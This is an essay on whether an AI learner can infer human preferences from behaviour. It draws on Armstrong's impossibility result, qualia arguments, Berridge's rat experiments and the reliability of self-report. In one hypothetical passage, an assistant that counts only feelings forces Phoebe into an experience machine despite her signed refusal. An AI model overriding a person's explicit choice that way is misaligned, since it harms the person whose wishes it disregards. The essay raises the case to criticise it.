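This is a strong objection to Sinhababu's comparison with brightness. The comparison shows that pleasure has a recognisable feel, but not that anyone ought to promote it. He suggests that goodness may turn out to be pleasure, just as water turned out to be H2O, but he only sketches the theory that would support this.

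The objection weakens Veedrac's argument much less. To find out what a person wants, a learner needs to know which room feels good to them, not whether pleasure has moral value. Veedrac can replace the first premise with a weaker one, that some states feel good and others feel bad, whatever anyone thinks about them. Carlsmith's nihilist already accepts that some things feel good, and someone who believes in no moral facts could accept this premise. Moral realism matters only when someone decides whether a machine should give people what feels good.

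### Could a machine that feels nothing find out?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behaviour can show whether a person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. Veedrac distinguished this problem from a computer not knowing that unhappiness feels bad. Veedrac thought the computer was missing a fact about consciousness, and that such facts were hard to learn but not unlearnable. A programmer who typed in "unhappiness feels bad" would be supplying domain knowledge, like telling a medical program that the kidneys filter blood, and a cleverer machine might have worked it out without being told.

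Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary challenges the claim that mental states are objectively knowable. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new. *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity* (Howell, 2007) concludes that all the objective information about the world is not enough to understand it completely. *Feeling pain for the very first time* (Kahane, 2009) argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new knowledge of value, and that theories that base value on people's attitudes have trouble explaining this.

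If pain teaches people something about value, that helps Veedrac's first premise but makes the second harder to defend. Hewitt thinks nobody could convey what these qualities are like to a person who had never felt them, just as nobody could convey colour to someone born blind. If she is right, a machine that feels nothing could not learn what they are like from descriptions, however clever it was.

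The word "objective" has two meanings here, which is part of the difficulty. Hewitt and Sinhababu call the badness of pain objective because nobody's opinion can change it. Howell's objective information is the kind that Mary could get through the screens in her room. Pain could be objectively bad in the first sense even if Mary could not learn this in her room. Veedrac imagined an observer that came to understand experience "through pure analysis", which is possible only if the badness of pain is objective in both senses.

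A machine without feelings might be able to sort brain states without knowing what pain is like, just as a person born blind can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and sort them from green ones with a light meter. It might discover that brain states fall into two families, A and B, with warm rooms producing A and shocks producing B, but it still would not know which family feels good. To take "this hurts" at face value, it would have to assume that people usually tell the truth about their feelings, and behaviour, including speech, cannot establish that.

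Anyone who had felt both a warm room and a shock could supply the missing bit by labelling A as the good family. Sinhababu argues that if two people have exactly the same experience, it must be good in both cases or in neither. The machine would still need to establish that people were having the same experience, but the similarity of human brains would be some evidence that they were.

Veedrac was right that a label such as "B feels bad" is not a normative assumption, because it is not about what people want or how rational they are. But Veedrac's argument still relies on the normative assumption that people seek what feels good.

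David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary learns no new fact and gains only abilities, such as being able to imagine red. If they are right, a machine without feelings could know every fact about pain. But Lewis also defined pain largely by its usual causes and effects, and one of its main effects is that people try to escape it. A learner that identified pain in this way would already have to know what people were trying to avoid.

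Veedrac therefore faces a trade-off. If badness consists mostly in the effects of a feeling, outsiders can learn about it, but it adds little to what they already knew from behaviour. If it consists in the feeling alone, it is independent evidence, but outsiders may be unable to learn it. Other effects, such as those on attention and mood, may not help, because pleasure affects these too, and the learner would have to know which mood was the good one.

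### A fact to discover or a premise to choose

Armstrong thought it obvious that people avoid misery because it is bad. But he saw a problem, because researchers are trying to work out what is bad from what people avoid.

Armstrong had denied that an outside observer would find any specific preferences in people. Veedrac asked him to imagine that this observer was superintelligent and had solved every mystery of the mind, including what experiences are like. By a preference, Veedrac meant roughly liking one thing more than another, and thought this observer would find people's preferences because liking is an emotional state they really have. The exchange in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* ends there.

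Armstrong could accept that such an observer would know how everything feels to people, but deny that it would know what they want. The observer would also need to be told that liking something more counts as preferring it. Veedrac could reply that this is what "prefer" means, as anyone who learned English would know. This is a reasonable reply about the word, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant should care about liking or about something else that people call wanting.

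In a separate post, Armstrong suggested that some of his disagreements were mostly about emphasis. He would say that nobody can deduce B without assuming A, and his critics would answer that A is obviously true, so B is too. Armstrong would then assume A himself. He compared himself to a moral anti-realist who chooses to accept A because it agrees with people's intuitions, and his critics to moral realists who say that A is true because it agrees with those intuitions. He saw little point in pursuing the difference.

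The difference matters little to a programmer who has already decided to tell a machine that people don't want shocks, but it matters more if the programmer leaves that premise out. A capable machine might fill the gap by itself if the premise is a fact it could discover, but if the premise is something people choose to accept, a machine that lacks it has made no mistake and has no reason to look for it. The difference also matters for unfamiliar creatures. A realist thinks there is a right answer to whether an octopus wants to avoid a shock, even if people's intuitions disagree, while an anti-realist would have to choose a premise for octopuses too.

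### What people want besides feelings

A learner that knew how everything felt to everyone could still be wrong about what people want. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked and make them think that everything was really happening. He expected people to refuse a lifetime in the machine because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

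Carlsmith gives the example of Phoebe, a physicist who prefers her real family and real physics to a somewhat more pleasant life in an experience machine. She has hung a signed refusal on her front door. Her neighbour Allan, who believes only pleasure and pain matter, kidnaps her and puts her in a machine anyway. A witness, Wendell, thinks Allan has done something terrible by overriding her choice, however pleasant her life in the machine may be.

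An assistant with perfect knowledge of Phoebe's feelings could do what Allan did. Suppose that her real life feels worth 6 and the machine would feel worth 7, but that she also values having a real family and doing real physics at 5, apart from how they feel. By her own standards, real life scores 11 and the machine scores 7. An assistant that counts only feelings compares 6 with 7 and puts her in the tank, which leaves her 4 worse off by her own standards even though the assistant is right about every feeling.

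The assistant could also explain away her refusal. If it assumes that people seek what feels good, it might conclude that Phoebe was aiming for the 7 and missed, just as the person at the smudged sign was aiming for warmth. Most people would say that the shock was a mistake and Phoebe's refusal was not, but that premise gives the assistant no reason to treat the two cases differently.

Some people would side with the assistant. *Contra hard moral anti-realism* argues that values began as rules of thumb for making experience better in the long run, and that someone who values anything else for its own sake may really value it as a means to better feelings. Its author offers to bet $2,000 against $1 that anyone being waterboarded would want to stop within three minutes. The bet is safe, but it shows only that people hate agony, which is compatible with caring about other things. A value can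 also outlast its origin. For example, someone who took up the violin to please a parent may later care about playing well for its own sake.

A hedonist could also say that Phoebe refuses because the idea of living a lie upsets her, so her choice is still about feelings. But once she was in the machine, she would forget the choice and stop being upset. If she cared only about feelings, she should accept one bad afternoon in exchange for decades of a more pleasant life.

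People may also refuse the machine partly because they like what is familiar. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. A refusal therefore may not show that someone values reality. Knowing how each life feels would not help an observer decide whether a person was attached to reality or to the life they already had.

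### Feelings, desires, judgements and choices

"What a person wants" can refer to at least four things: a *felt state*, which is how something feels when it happens; a *felt desire*, which is a pull towards or away from something, such as a craving; a *judgement* about which option would be better; or the person's actual *choice*. The table compares these in four cases, including de Font-Reaulx's example of Miriam, who has a flu vaccination although she dislikes injections.

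| Case | Feels better at the time | Felt desire | Judgement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room or shock | Warm room | Warm room | Warm room | Warm room |
| Phoebe and the machine | Machine | Real life | Real life | Real life |
| Miriam's injection | No injection | No injection | Injection | Injection |
| Smoker who no longer enjoys smoking and is trying to quit | Little difference | Smoking | Quitting | Smoking |

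The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have found evidence that "wanting" something and "liking" it depend on partly different brain processes, which is why a craving can persist when the pleasure has faded. Counting satisfied desires can therefore be as misleading as counting pleasures. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. Someone who took it would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for more, and would satisfy that desire at once. Many people would judge that this addiction would not improve the person's life, even though they would satisfy thousands of strong desires.

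Knowing which feelings are good and bad lets a learner fill in only one column of the table. That is enough in the case of the two doors, where all four columns agree. For Miriam, the learner could correct the answer by adding up her feelings over the whole winter, since having the flu feels much worse than an injection. Adding up Phoebe's feelings would not help, because the machine feels better to her even over her whole life.

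### Using pain to calibrate the learner

A learner could use its knowledge of feelings to check how people's planners work, without treating good feelings as people's only goal. The shock could serve as a reference point, like the fire that shows which way a thermometer runs. If the learner knows that the shock feels terrible, and assumes that people don't want to feel terrible, it can conclude that a person who always takes the other door has a working planner and not a reversed one.

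The learner could then apply this conclusion to goals that have little to do with feelings. If Phoebe's planner works in the same way, her refusal of the machine is evidence that she wants her real life, even though the machine would feel better. The learner could limit its assumption that people seek what feels good to extreme cases such as shocks, where feelings, desires, judgements and choices usually agree.

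This method would not identify people's mistakes, because a planner that usually works can still fail when a sign is smudged or the person fears change. It also depends heavily on the case used for calibration. If people were trying to reach the states that feel terrible, and always failing, the learner would mistake a reversed planner for a working one and infer the opposite of all their other goals too.

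## Whether a creature could pursue what feels bad

Veedrac's argument depends on the premise that people seek what feels good, yet Veedrac had also asked why a species could not evolve to maximise its own misery. It seemed to Veedrac too much of a coincidence that creatures just happen to pursue what feels good. Veedrac expected there to be a reason but could not give one.

If no creature could aim at what feels bad, a learner can infer which of the two rooms a person is aiming for from how the rooms feel. If creatures only tend to aim at what feels good, the learner also needs information about how strong that tendency is and when it fails.

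### Inverted Ian

In *You Can't be Both a Qualia Realist & a Moral Anti-Realist*, the philosopher Philip Goff describes an imaginary friend called Inverted Ian, who lives in a universe where pain attracts and pleasure repels. Eating causes Ian terrible pain, and the pain makes him keep eating. He has no further aim, such as staying healthy, that would make the pain worth bearing. A stab wound gives him great pleasure, and the pleasure makes him avoid knives. Anyone watching would take him for an ordinary man. According to Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*, creatures like this would even scream and run away when stabbed.

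At the two doors, Ian tries to enter the warm room and succeeds, though it feels to him the way a shock feels to other people. A learner that knew exactly how Ian felt, and assumed that everyone seeks what feels good, would conclude that he wanted the shock and kept failing to get it. A helpful assistant would then push him into the room with the shock, which he would enjoy but fight to get out of. Asking him would not help, since he talks like everyone else and says that the warm room is lovely.

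Whether Ian is possible depends on what pain is. Analytic functionalists hold that the word "pain" means a state with a certain role, which includes making a creature avoid whatever causes it. Eating puts Ian in a state that makes him eat more, so by this definition the state isn't pain, and the story contradicts itself. According to Scientific American, Dennett saw no sense in separating how a creature feels from how it and its inner parts behave.

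Other theories are more compatible with Ian's existence. Most physicalists think that pain is a brain process but that scientists have to find out which one. If it is the process that causes avoidance, nobody could be in pain without being driven to avoid something, but physicalism alone does not imply that it is. Interactionist dualists think that feelings are not physical and that they move the body according to laws of nature, so Ian could exist if those laws were different. Epiphenomenalists think that brain processes produce feelings, which have no effects. On this view Ian's pain could accompany his eating but could not cause it.

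Functionalism rules Ian out, but this doesn't help a learner much. As in Lewis's difficulty, the learner must already know which states a creature tries to escape. On the negated reading of the person at the two doors, the person is trying to get the shock, so the shock is pleasant by definition. Reversing the goal and the planner also reverses the feeling. Defining pain by what it makes the body do would avoid this, but the learner would then learn nothing beyond the behaviour.

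### Why burning hurts

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), attacked the "automaton-theory", the view that feelings have no effects. He observed that starvation, suffocation, burns and wounds are disagreeable, while food, rest and a healthy body are pleasant. Herbert Spencer and others had explained this by natural selection. For example, an animal that enjoyed suffocating, and put its head under water for that pleasure, would die within minutes. James pointed out that this explanation works only if feelings affect what animals do. If they don't, burning could feel delightful and breathing agonizing without changing how long any animal lived.

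Karl Popper gave a simpler version in 1978. He argued that useless features do not evolve, so a mind with no effects could not have evolved. But as Frank Jackson pointed out in 1982, useless features often come with useful ones. The weight of a polar bear's coat does the bear no good, but the bear cannot have a warm coat without it. Pain could likewise be a useless by-product of a brain process that saves lives. This reply does not answer James's question of why the by-product of being burnt should be pain rather than delight.

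The table compares two creatures in a universe where pain repels and pleasure attracts with two in Ian's universe, where pain attracts and pleasure repels.

| Universe | Damage feels | Food feels | What the creature does | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain repels | Painful | Pleasant | Avoids damage and eats | Many |
| Pain repels | Pleasant | Painful | Seeks damage and starves | None |
| Pain attracts | Painful | Pleasant | Seeks damage and starves | None |
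| Pain attracts | Pleasant | Painful | Avoids damage and eats | Many |

Ordinary animals are in the first row and Ian is in the last. Natural selection eliminates creatures in the middle two rows and doesn't distinguish between those in the other two. It can explain why damage hurts in a universe where pain repels, but not why pain repels. Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, makes the same point and credits it to Dustin Crummett and Brian Cutter, and to Goff.

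This partly answers Veedrac. A species could evolve to seek its own misery, provided that misery attracted it. But if one law connects feeling and action in every creature, Ian's species could not exist in the same world as ours, and a learner would need to discover the law's direction only once.

William Robinson and Joseph Corabi thought that this kind of problem defeated James. As Mørch restates their objection in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, saying that feelings have effects doesn't specify which effects they have. A dualist can explain the match between pain and avoidance by adding a law that pain causes avoidance, but an epiphenomenalist can explain it equally well by adding a law that whatever causes avoidance also produces pain. Mørch accepts that the objection succeeds against James's argument as philosophers have usually understood it.

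The match might also be luck. If pain and pleasure could each attract, repel or do nothing, and all nine combinations were equally likely, the actual one would have a probability of 1/9. Mørch gives no exact figure, but she thinks a different arrangement was more likely than not, which is reason enough to look for an explanation. The match can't be explained by saying that only creatures with matching feelings would be around to wonder about it, because Ian's species would be around too.

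### Pain that repels because of how it feels

Mørch's own explanation is the *phenomenal powers view*, which holds that pain makes people try to avoid it simply by feeling bad, and pleasure makes them try to pursue it simply by feeling good. On this view, no separate law connects the feeling to its effect, so Ian is impossible.

Mørch's main support is a thought experiment about Maya, who has never been able to feel pain and has grown up too isolated to know what it makes people do. After doctors cure her, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know from this single experience that the feeling would make anyone try to avoid it unless they had some other motive. Physical properties are different, since nobody could tell from holding a heavy object once how fast such objects fall.

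Maya might know this only because evolution built the expectation into her brain. Mørch replies that people can imagine exceptions to their other built-in expectations, such as one object moving another without touching it, but cannot imagine pain attracting someone purely by how it feels. This reply is not very convincing, because Maya also feels herself recoil from the nail. Her experience may already include the urge to get away, in which case she has observed the effect of pain once rather than predicted it from the feeling alone.

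People with pain asymbolia say that they feel pain but do not mind it, so their pain seems not to repel them. Like Hewitt on morphine, Mørch separates the sensation from the unpleasantness and says that these patients have only the sensation. She concedes that her view may conflict with physicalism, since physics describes no quality whose effects a person could predict in Maya's way. Wright (2024), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, also defends James but argues that the explanation needs a causal power of the self as well.

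Even if Mørch is right, a bad feeling only makes a creature *try* to avoid it. She suggests that natural selection may favour creatures whose attempts succeed. However, a creature that enjoyed injury but always failed to get hurt would survive too, just like the failing shock-seeker. This is a serious problem for a learner that tries to infer feelings from the fact that the creature's ancestors survived. A learner that already knows how each room feels doesn't have this problem, because it can tell what the creature is trying to do and see that its planner is reversed.

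The view also allows other motives to outweigh pain. Mørch mentions people who clean a wound, accept a punishment they think they deserve, or put up with pain for a greater pleasure. So even if people necessarily try to avoid what feels bad, an observer could not conclude that whatever a person pursues feels good.

### Psychophysical harmony

Cutter and Crummett treat pain as one case of a wider pattern they call *psychophysical harmony*. According to Premier Unbelievable, a Christian discussion site, they define it as the striking coincidence that mind and body correspond in advantageous ways. In one of Saad's examples, someone who sees a treasure chest judges that they are seeing one. In another, people have more reason to escape a severe pain than a mild one and behave accordingly. If two people chosen at random swapped experiences while their bodies carried on as before, much of this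 fit would almost certainly disappear. With so many details to match, luck is a far worse explanation than it was when the odds were one in nine.

Cutter and Crummett conclude that harmony is strong evidence for God, or at least against the usual naturalistic kind of atheism. A benevolent God might want creatures to be able to respond rationally to their experiences. Mørch sets this explanation aside because theism has its own problems, including the existence of evil. That problem is hard to avoid here, since a benevolent designer could presumably have made animals avoid fire by giving them a feeling milder than agony.

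Others accept the puzzle but give different answers. The essay in Scientific American calls the appeal to God an overreaction and proposes laws of nature that work towards future goals, one of which could be agreement between feeling and behaviour. Saad argues that harmony supports panpsychism, the view that nearly everything physical is conscious. Most minds would then lack harmony, and the few that have it would be less remarkable. An analytic functionalist would deny that there is a puzzle. Mørch agrees that a convincing analysis of the word "pain" would remove the puzzle, but she thinks most people's concept of how pain feels is distinct from their concept of what it does.

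All these writers assume that feeling and behaviour match in ordinary people, and they disagree only about why. None of them gives a learner a reason to doubt it. But if Saad's panpsychist is right, the match is a local exception, and a learner could not assume it for an unfamiliar kind of mind.

### Wanting without liking

None of Ian's feelings match his behaviour. Berridge and his colleagues study narrower mismatches, in which one particular thing attracts an animal more than the animal enjoys it. They use "wanting" to mean a pull that draws the animal's attention and movement towards a thing and anything associated with it, and "liking" to mean the pleasure of actually getting the thing.

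Rats cannot report pleasure, so researchers film their faces. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. In 1989, Berridge and colleagues tested rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. These rats would have starved next to a pile of food. But they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths, so they seemed to like sugar without wanting it.

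Facial expressions are behaviour too, and Ian would lick his lips at food that caused him agony. Researchers using the test assume that lip-licking goes with pleasure in rats because it does in people who can describe the taste. This is reasonable for a fellow mammal, but it means that they can find mismatches between behaviour and feeling only by assuming that the two match in other cases.

### The shock rod

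Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tried to make rats want something painful. They used a virus to make neurons respond to light in the central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, and implanted optical fibres to deliver the light. Each rat explored a chamber containing a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire. Whenever the rat came within 2 centimetres of the rod, a laser stimulated its amygdala. The main comparison was between 16 rats treated this way and six control rats whose neurons did not respond to the laser.

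The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Most of them also kicked bedding towards it, a standard defence against a threat. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. On the third day, two-thirds of them chewed the rod. When the researchers blocked the way to the rod with a large obstacle, all five rats they tested climbed over it, about five times each per session. In another chamber, stimulated rats poked their noses into a hole far more often to hear a sound that had accompanied the rod than to hear one from their home cage.

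Warlow and colleagues used indirect signs to judge whether the rats liked the shocks. The stimulated rats flinched when the rod shocked them, just as the controls did. In an earlier study, the same kind of stimulation had made rats pursue sugar more eagerly without increasing their facial signs of liking it. When the researchers paired the stimulation with a tone that predicted an unavoidable foot shock, the rats froze for longer at the tone, whereas a painkiller should have made them less afraid.

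The flinches are weak evidence, because they could be reflexes without feeling, as in Hewitt's spinal-injury case. The freezing is better evidence, though it comes from a different situation with a stronger shock. Warlow and colleagues accept that the stimulation may have slightly numbed a few rats' mouths. Their claim that they produced wanting without any liking is therefore plausible, but goes slightly beyond what they measured.

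The rats do not seem to have put up with the shocks just because the laser itself was pleasant. When they could earn the laser alone by touching a metal spout, only 4 of 19 in the shock-rod group did so with any enthusiasm. The rats also were not attracted to a dummy rod that triggered the laser but gave no shock.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and found that stimulating only the amygdala neurons with D1 dopamine receptors was enough to attract rats to the electrified rod. These rats took about 14 shocks per session over three days, compared with fewer than two for the controls. Stimulating either of two other kinds of neuron did not have this effect. When the researchers turned off the laser and left the rod electrified, the D1 rats' average fell to about two shocks. It rose to between 11 and 12 when the laser came back on.

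More rats worked for the laser alone this time, so Nguyen and Berridge compared those that did with those that did not. Among the rats with general amygdala stimulation, the 12 that worked for the laser averaged 16.9 shocks and the seven that did not averaged 14.5. Any rat could have had the laser without pain by sitting close to the rod without touching it, but none did. The laser's own appeal may still have contributed. D1 rats that worked for the laser climbed over an obstacle to the rod and got a shock about twice as often as those that did not, but with only four rats in the second group, the difference was not statistically significant.

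Both papers suggest that the rats wanted the rod and not the shocks. The rats sniffed the rod closely, and sometimes held back a paw for a moment before touching it. This is compatible with Mørch's view, since a rat repelled by the pain will still approach the rod if the stimulation attracts it more strongly.

The dummy rod is harder for her to explain. Removing the shock should have made the rod more attractive by removing the push away from it, but the attraction disappeared. Warlow and colleagues suggest that any strong event, pleasant or unpleasant, activates the brain's motivational circuits, and that the stimulation can turn this activity into attraction. If so, the shock adds to the attraction by activating those circuits, and its unpleasantness may contribute nothing. Nobody has yet separated the effect of this activation from the effect of the unpleasantness.

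### People who choose something unpleasant

In 2006, Andrew Evans and colleagues scanned people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom compulsively took too much of their dopamine medication. Patients whose brains released more dopamine in response to the drug reported wanting it more, but not liking it more. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it is the pattern Berridge's work predicts.

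People sometimes choose shocks too. In a study published in 2014, Timothy Wilson and colleagues left volunteers alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes, with nothing to do except press a button that gave them an electric shock. The main count included only volunteers who had already felt the shock and said they would pay to avoid it. Of these, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed the button at least once. They were probably bored or curious, so the shock need not have attracted them as the rod attracted the rats. But an observer who assumed that people choose whatever feels best would have concluded that these volunteers enjoyed electric shocks.

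### What a learner may assume

The exceptions are narrow. The rats were attracted to one object, and mostly lost interest within a session once the laser was off. A learner may assume that people usually, but not always, seek what feels good, provided it allows for conditions such as addiction, boredom, or a cause that someone is willing to suffer for.

A learner that checks many outcomes can tell a working planner from a reversed one even if people only usually aim for what feels better. Suppose the learner knows which option feels better in each of ten unrelated pairs, and that people aim for the better-feeling option 95% of the time. It sees a person end up with the better-feeling option in nine of the ten pairs. If the person's planner always achieves its aim, each of those nine outcomes has a probability of 0.95 and the exception has a probability of 0.05. If the planner always achieves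 the opposite, these probabilities are swapped. If both planners were equally likely at first, the odds in favour of the working one are now 19^8, or about 17 billion to one. This calculation treats the ten cases as independent, and an addiction that distorted several of them at once would weaken the evidence.

The learner still needs a source for the 95% figure. If people aimed for the worse-feeling option 95% of the time, the same choices would favour a reversed planner by equally large odds. The learner's confidence that the planner works therefore has the same kind of upper limit as its confidence about the sign of β.

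We cannot get the figure from behaviour. Functionalists would get it from the meaning of "pain", and Mørch from the feeling itself. People can also draw on their own experience. Someone who has burnt a hand and snatched it away remembers pain and trying to escape it, whereas Ian would remember a delightful sensation and an urge to escape it.

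## Using human judgement about other humans

People judge what others want all the time, and they usually agree. Anyone who sees a stranger snatch a hand off a hot stove assumes the burn was unpleasant. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to these onlookers as much as to a machine, because they also see only behaviour. They must therefore add assumptions, and since they mostly agree, their assumptions must be similar. A machine that used the same assumptions would have the missing information, even if nobody had settled what pain is.

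### Why the judgement feels like proof

In a 2019 follow-up, Armstrong set out a strong objection to his own theorem. A person, H, watches another person, K, and forms a view of what K wants. K often agrees with this view, and H can use it to predict what K will do next. H therefore seems to have inferred K's preferences from K's behaviour, and to have evidence that the inference is right.

Armstrong explained this by crediting people with two pieces of mental machinery. An *empathy module*, E, takes someone's past behaviour and estimates what they want. A *prediction module*, P, takes that estimate and forecasts what they will do. Evolution gave everyone nearly the same modules, so if J is a second onlooker,

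E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K).

Here h_K is K's behaviour as other people see it, and ȟ_K is K's history as K knows it from the inside, including private deliberation. H and J agree about K, and K agrees with them, because all three have similar modules. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since similar modules can make the same mistakes.

Successful predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because P evolved to work with whatever E produces. Another species could have an empathy module that returns −R wherever ours returns R, and a prediction module that reverses the sign before forecasting. Its members would predict one another exactly as well as people do, because the two reversals cancel. They would also agree with one another, and each would confirm what the others think of it. But they would all believe that a person who walks into the warm room wanted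 the shock.

One of Armstrong's commenters objected that a proof like his would also show that computers have no files, since someone who simulated every particle in a computer could predict its behaviour without mentioning files. A rough definition, such as "files are what you see when you click on the file viewer", solves the problem well enough. The commenter suggested a similar definition for values, that people's actions serve their values better than most possible actions would, which is the competence assumption again. Though meant as an objection, the comparison also fits Armstrong's account, because E works like a file viewer. What the viewer displays depends on what is on the disk, but a viewer that showed every photograph as a negative would depend on the disk just as closely.

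### Where shared judgement runs out

Armstrong accepted that people can infer preferences from behaviour if they are allowed to use E, and he advised anyone judging another person to trust their gut. He thought the theorem mattered more to programmers of powerful AI, for three reasons.

E and P work well only in typical situations. They would start to fail if people could rewrite their own minds or merge with machines. Armstrong counted the universe of *Star Trek* as more typical than seventh-century China, because television aliens are mostly slight variants of modern humans. He later worked on this problem directly, and in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) he describes *model splintering*, in which the concepts behind a goal break down. His example is the ether, which physicists once thought carried light. When they gave it up, they had to carry their old results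 over into a new framework. A machine that had learned what "wanting" means from ordinary people would face a similar task with someone who could delete their own fear of shocks.

The modules also differ between people and between cultures. Armstrong cites a 1984 study in which the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans tended to explain an action by the kind of person who did it, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. In one case, a lawyer had a motorcycle accident, left his injured passenger at a hospital and went on to court. An American called the lawyer irresponsible, while an Indian said he had a duty to be in court for his client. A learner with the American's module would infer that the lawyer cared little about his passenger, whereas one with the Indian's would infer that he cared but had a conflicting obligation. Miller found little difference between young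 children in the two countries, which suggests that people learn part of E from those around them. Neither explanation treats the passenger's injury as something good, so such differences affect the inferred strength of a preference more than its sign.

Finally, a programmer has to get E and P into the machine, which Moravec's paradox suggests will be hard. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* concedes that human empathy does not help with this "unless we manage to get our empathy machine into an AI".

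### Building a clickbait filter

Programmers can put their own empathy into a machine without noticing. Armstrong's example was a company that wants to remove clickbait, which people click on but would not really want to see. The table shows the programmers' steps through the project.

| What the programmers do | What they have to judge |
|---|---|
| Collect the first examples of clickbait | Which articles people clicked on without really wanting them |
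| Train a neural network to find posts that get similar engagement | Which kinds of engagement matter |
| Label the clear cases among these posts, and add them to the training and test sets | Which cases are clear |
| Adjust the settings and retrain several times | When the results look good enough to stop |
| Run the filter on all posts and audit a sample | Which decisions were errors |
| Inspect the network and remove accidental features | Which features really belong to clickbait |

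The last step can require knowing what people want, which sets it apart from ordinary debugging. Networks that learned to recognise dumbbells also learned to look for the arms holding them, and an engineer can remove that error without knowing what people want. But if a clickbait filter has learned to look for celebrities' names, whether that is an error depends on whether readers want celebrity gossip.

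The company cannot answer the question from its data, because different accounts of what readers wanted fit the same clicks. Suppose 10,000 people open an article and 7,000 leave within five seconds. A programmer will probably think those 7,000 were disappointed, but on the greedy reading they wanted a five-second look and got one.

A filter for photographs of dogs would also need human labels, but Armstrong points out that "dog" has a fairly objective definition for the labels to approximate. A clickbait label has to match what the reader wanted, and the programmer's only source for that is E. Testing the filter does not solve this problem, because the same people labelled the test set. A score of 98% means only that the filter agrees with the programmers 98% of the time, even if they all wrongly believe that nobody enjoys gossip.

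Armstrong did not object to this method, and thought it might be the only one available for now. He asked programmers to notice when they were relying on their own judgement, to check whether other people shared it, and to expect the filter to do badly on unfamiliar material. When a commenter asked how he knew it would do badly there, Armstrong answered that chess masters had not found it easy to write chess programs, and that those programs could not play other games. The chess example is weak evidence about a filter that learns from examples, since programmers wrote the rules of early chess programs by hand. The commenter suggested a closer comparison, a system that learns to play teaching games of Go by watching a master play students. Armstrong wondered how such a system would respond if an opponent did something no master would do, such as giving away a piece for nothing. He hoped to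 test this in an experiment.

### "I should be exercising"

The company could also ask its readers whether they regretted clicking. The critic who cited people's remarks about exercise in a comment on Kokotajlo's post thought that such evidence rules out the degenerate pairs. If a learner's account of a person must make those remarks true, and the person adds that their reward function is not empty, the indifferent and greedy readings fail. Kokotajlo agreed that this was an important difference between people and physics, since physics has no comparable self-reports.

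As Armstrong pointed out, a learner can take such remarks as true only by assuming that people are sincere. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives an example of what happens without that assumption. A guard either always tells the truth or always lies, and people prefer either cake or death. An AI asks the guard which they prefer, and the guard answers "cake". That leaves two of the four possibilities, a truthful guard with people who prefer cake or a lying guard with people who prefer death, so the AI still can't tell which people prefer.

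If the AI was 90% sure that the guard was truthful and had no view about cake, the guard's saying "cake" makes it 90% sure that people want cake. Repeating the question a hundred times leaves it at 90%. If three guards whose honesty was independent all said "cake", the odds would be 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1. If one sergeant had trained them all to lie or all to tell the truth, the odds would stay at 9 to 1. Armstrong's account of shared modules suggests that people are more like the guards with one sergeant. A billion people saying that they hate shocks would therefore be much weaker evidence than a billion independent witnesses saying so.

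A learner can check people's honesty on subjects other than their own wants. For example, it can see whether a sign is smudged, ask a person about it, and find that they nearly always answer correctly. The hypothesis that someone is truthful about signs, doors and the weather but always wrong about their own wants needs a special exception, which a simplicity prior penalises. People's testimony about their wants is therefore more useful than the guard example suggests.

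But the negated reading can avoid the exception by changing the meaning of "want". People say "I want that" about things they go on to pursue. A learner that inferred the word's meaning from this use could take it to mean "aim for", or "aim to avoid, and always end up with". Under either meaning, "I want the warm room" is true and the speaker is honest. This is why Armstrong said that testimony also requires the learner to solve the symbol grounding problem. Somebody who knows what "want" means would have to tell the learner which meaning is right.

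Once the learner knows the sign, testimony can help it judge whether a particular action was a mistake, which behaviour leaves unclear. If someone watches television nine evenings out of ten and says that they should be exercising, the remark is evidence against the greedy reading that they did what they wanted every evening. The learner still has to allow for people who say things to impress others, like Kokotajlo's conspicuous donor.

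Sincere people can also be wrong about themselves. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapped some of the photographs before asking for reasons. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. K's view of K's own wants may therefore depend less on private knowledge than Armstrong's ȟ_K suggests, and more on K applying the same empathy module that everyone else uses.

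### Building preferences from people's own mental models

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda builds on his idea of proto-preferences. Its basic unit is the *partial preference*, a comparison someone makes inside a mental model between two situations that differ in one respect. Someone might wish to be rich rather than poor, avoid an alley for fear of muggers, or think an embarrassing moment would be worse with people watching. The machine would collect these comparisons, including ones the person would make if the question came up, and work out what the symbols in them refer to. It would then combine them into a single utility function, U_H.

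Some partial preferences are about other preferences, and these *meta-preferences* can change how much the others count. Suppose, for illustration, that someone's wish to exercise this week has a weight of 2 and their wish to watch television tonight has a weight of 3. If they also hold that their considered plans should count double against passing moods, the wish to exercise becomes the stronger one, by 4 to 3. An evening of television could then count as a mistake by the person's own standards, without an outsider having to judge it.

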